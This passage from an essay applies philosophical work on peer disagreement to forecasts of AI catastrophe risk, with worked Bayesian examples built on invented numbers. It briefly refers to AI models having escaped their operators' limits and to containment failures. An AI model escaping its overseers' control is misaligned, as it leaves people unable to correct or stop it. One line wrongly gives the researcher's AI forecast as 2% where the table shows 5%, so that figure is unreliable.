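In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that when someone equally well informed and equally clever reaches a different conclusion, a person should give both views equal weight. He imagines two equally good judges of a horse race who disagree about which horse won. Neither should favour their own verdict merely because it is their own. If they did so race after race, each could conclude that they were the better judge just by counting the disagreements, without ever checking who was right.

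*Epistemology of Disagreement* (David Christensen, 2007) describes two friends, equally reliable at mental arithmetic, who work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, and that each must explain the disagreement without relying on the calculation in dispute, since "my answer is right, so my friend must have slipped" assumes what is at issue. The case is different if the friend says $450, more than the whole bill, because common sense shows that something has gone wrong.

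Thomas Kelly disagrees, arguing in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that someone who has weighed the evidence correctly need not revise their view because an equally able person has weighed it badly. His later *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) takes the more moderate position that an opponent's opinion is evidence, but the original evidence still counts, and how far to revise one's view depends on both. Otherwise, two people who had both misread the evidence could make their beliefs reasonable just by splitting the difference.

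Elga's equal weight rule may require little of the two AI camps, because it applies to people who regard each other as equally likely to be right. He points out that opponents in a dispute such as abortion usually disagree about many connected questions as well, so neither sees the other as an equal. The collaboration's participants were in a similar position, since each side mostly discounted it when people on the other side changed their minds. The rule therefore gives the least guidance in the large disputes where people most want it.

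An outsider has no verdict of their own to defend, so for them equal weight becomes a question of how much to trust each camp. With equal trust, the collaboration's final medians give

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 0.12\% \approx 10\%$$

If the outsider trusts the sceptics three times as much as the concerned side, the combined estimate is about 5%. On Christensen's view, the outsider should set these weights without using the forecasts themselves. Someone who dismisses the concerned side because 20% sounds hysterical, or the sceptics because 0.12% sounds complacent, has already taken a side. Forecasting records are a fairer basis for the weights, and so far they justify only a small departure from equal trust.

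Under Kelly's approach, outsiders should evaluate the arguments themselves. That is good advice for anyone able to judge them, but both camps already believe they have read the evidence correctly, and a layperson cannot use his approach to tell which has. A sensible compromise is to start with roughly equal trust in both camps and adjust it based on whatever parts of the dispute one can check. For example, an outsider can find out whether AI models really have escaped their operators' limits, or notice when someone multiplies the probabilities of several steps as if they were independent.

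### Sorting a disagreement into its parts

Before deciding whom to trust, it helps to find out what the disagreement is about. Two people can go through four steps:

1. Write down the outcome, cause and end date, and have both people answer the same question.
2. Exchange any evidence that only one of them has, and record new forecasts.
3. Ask what each believed before a particular piece of evidence, and how strongly it moved them.
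4. Have each assume the other's probabilities and say what they would then do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear analyst calls nuclear war the greater threat, at 3%, and an AI researcher says AI is, at 20%. The analyst turns out to mean ten million deaths by the end of 2035, while the researcher means an existential catastrophe by 2100. When both use the analyst's outcome and date, their forecasts look like this:

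| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear analyst | 3% | 0.3% |
| AI researcher | 2% | 5% |

They nearly agree about nuclear war, but their AI estimates still differ by a factor of about 17, so they should spend their time on AI.

The researcher then describes the containment failures of summer 2026, which the analyst hadn't followed. The analyst doubles their AI forecast to 0.6%. The researcher learns what nuclear specialists think could set off a war, but keeps their own AI forecast at 2%. Exchanging evidence has halved the ratio between their AI forecasts, but the analyst still ranks nuclear war first.

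To separate starting beliefs (priors) from the reading of evidence, they can use Bayes' rule, which says that the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The researcher recalls putting the AI risk at 2% before the incidents, so they multiplied the odds by about 2.6. The analyst's odds doubled. The researcher's odds are now about 8.7 times the analyst's, which splits into

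$$8.7 \approx 6.8 \times 1.3$$

where 6.8 is the ratio of their starting odds and 1.3 is the ratio of the weights they gave the incidents. Most of what remains comes from what they believed beforehand. They could now ask why, and might find the same contrast that Rosenberg and colleagues found, between someone who expects the world to change slowly and someone who expects a more capable species to displace a less capable one. More news about containment failures won't resolve that quickly, because they already read such news in much the same way.

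Finally, each decides where the next grant should go using the other's probabilities. If the analyst would now fund AI safety, their dispute about funding comes from their forecasts. If the researcher would still fund AI safety, the reason could be a difference in values, such as how much future generations count, or a belief that AI safety is more neglected, which is a factual claim they can check.

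The AI camps may be closer on policy than in their forecasts. Several sceptics in the collaboration considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.
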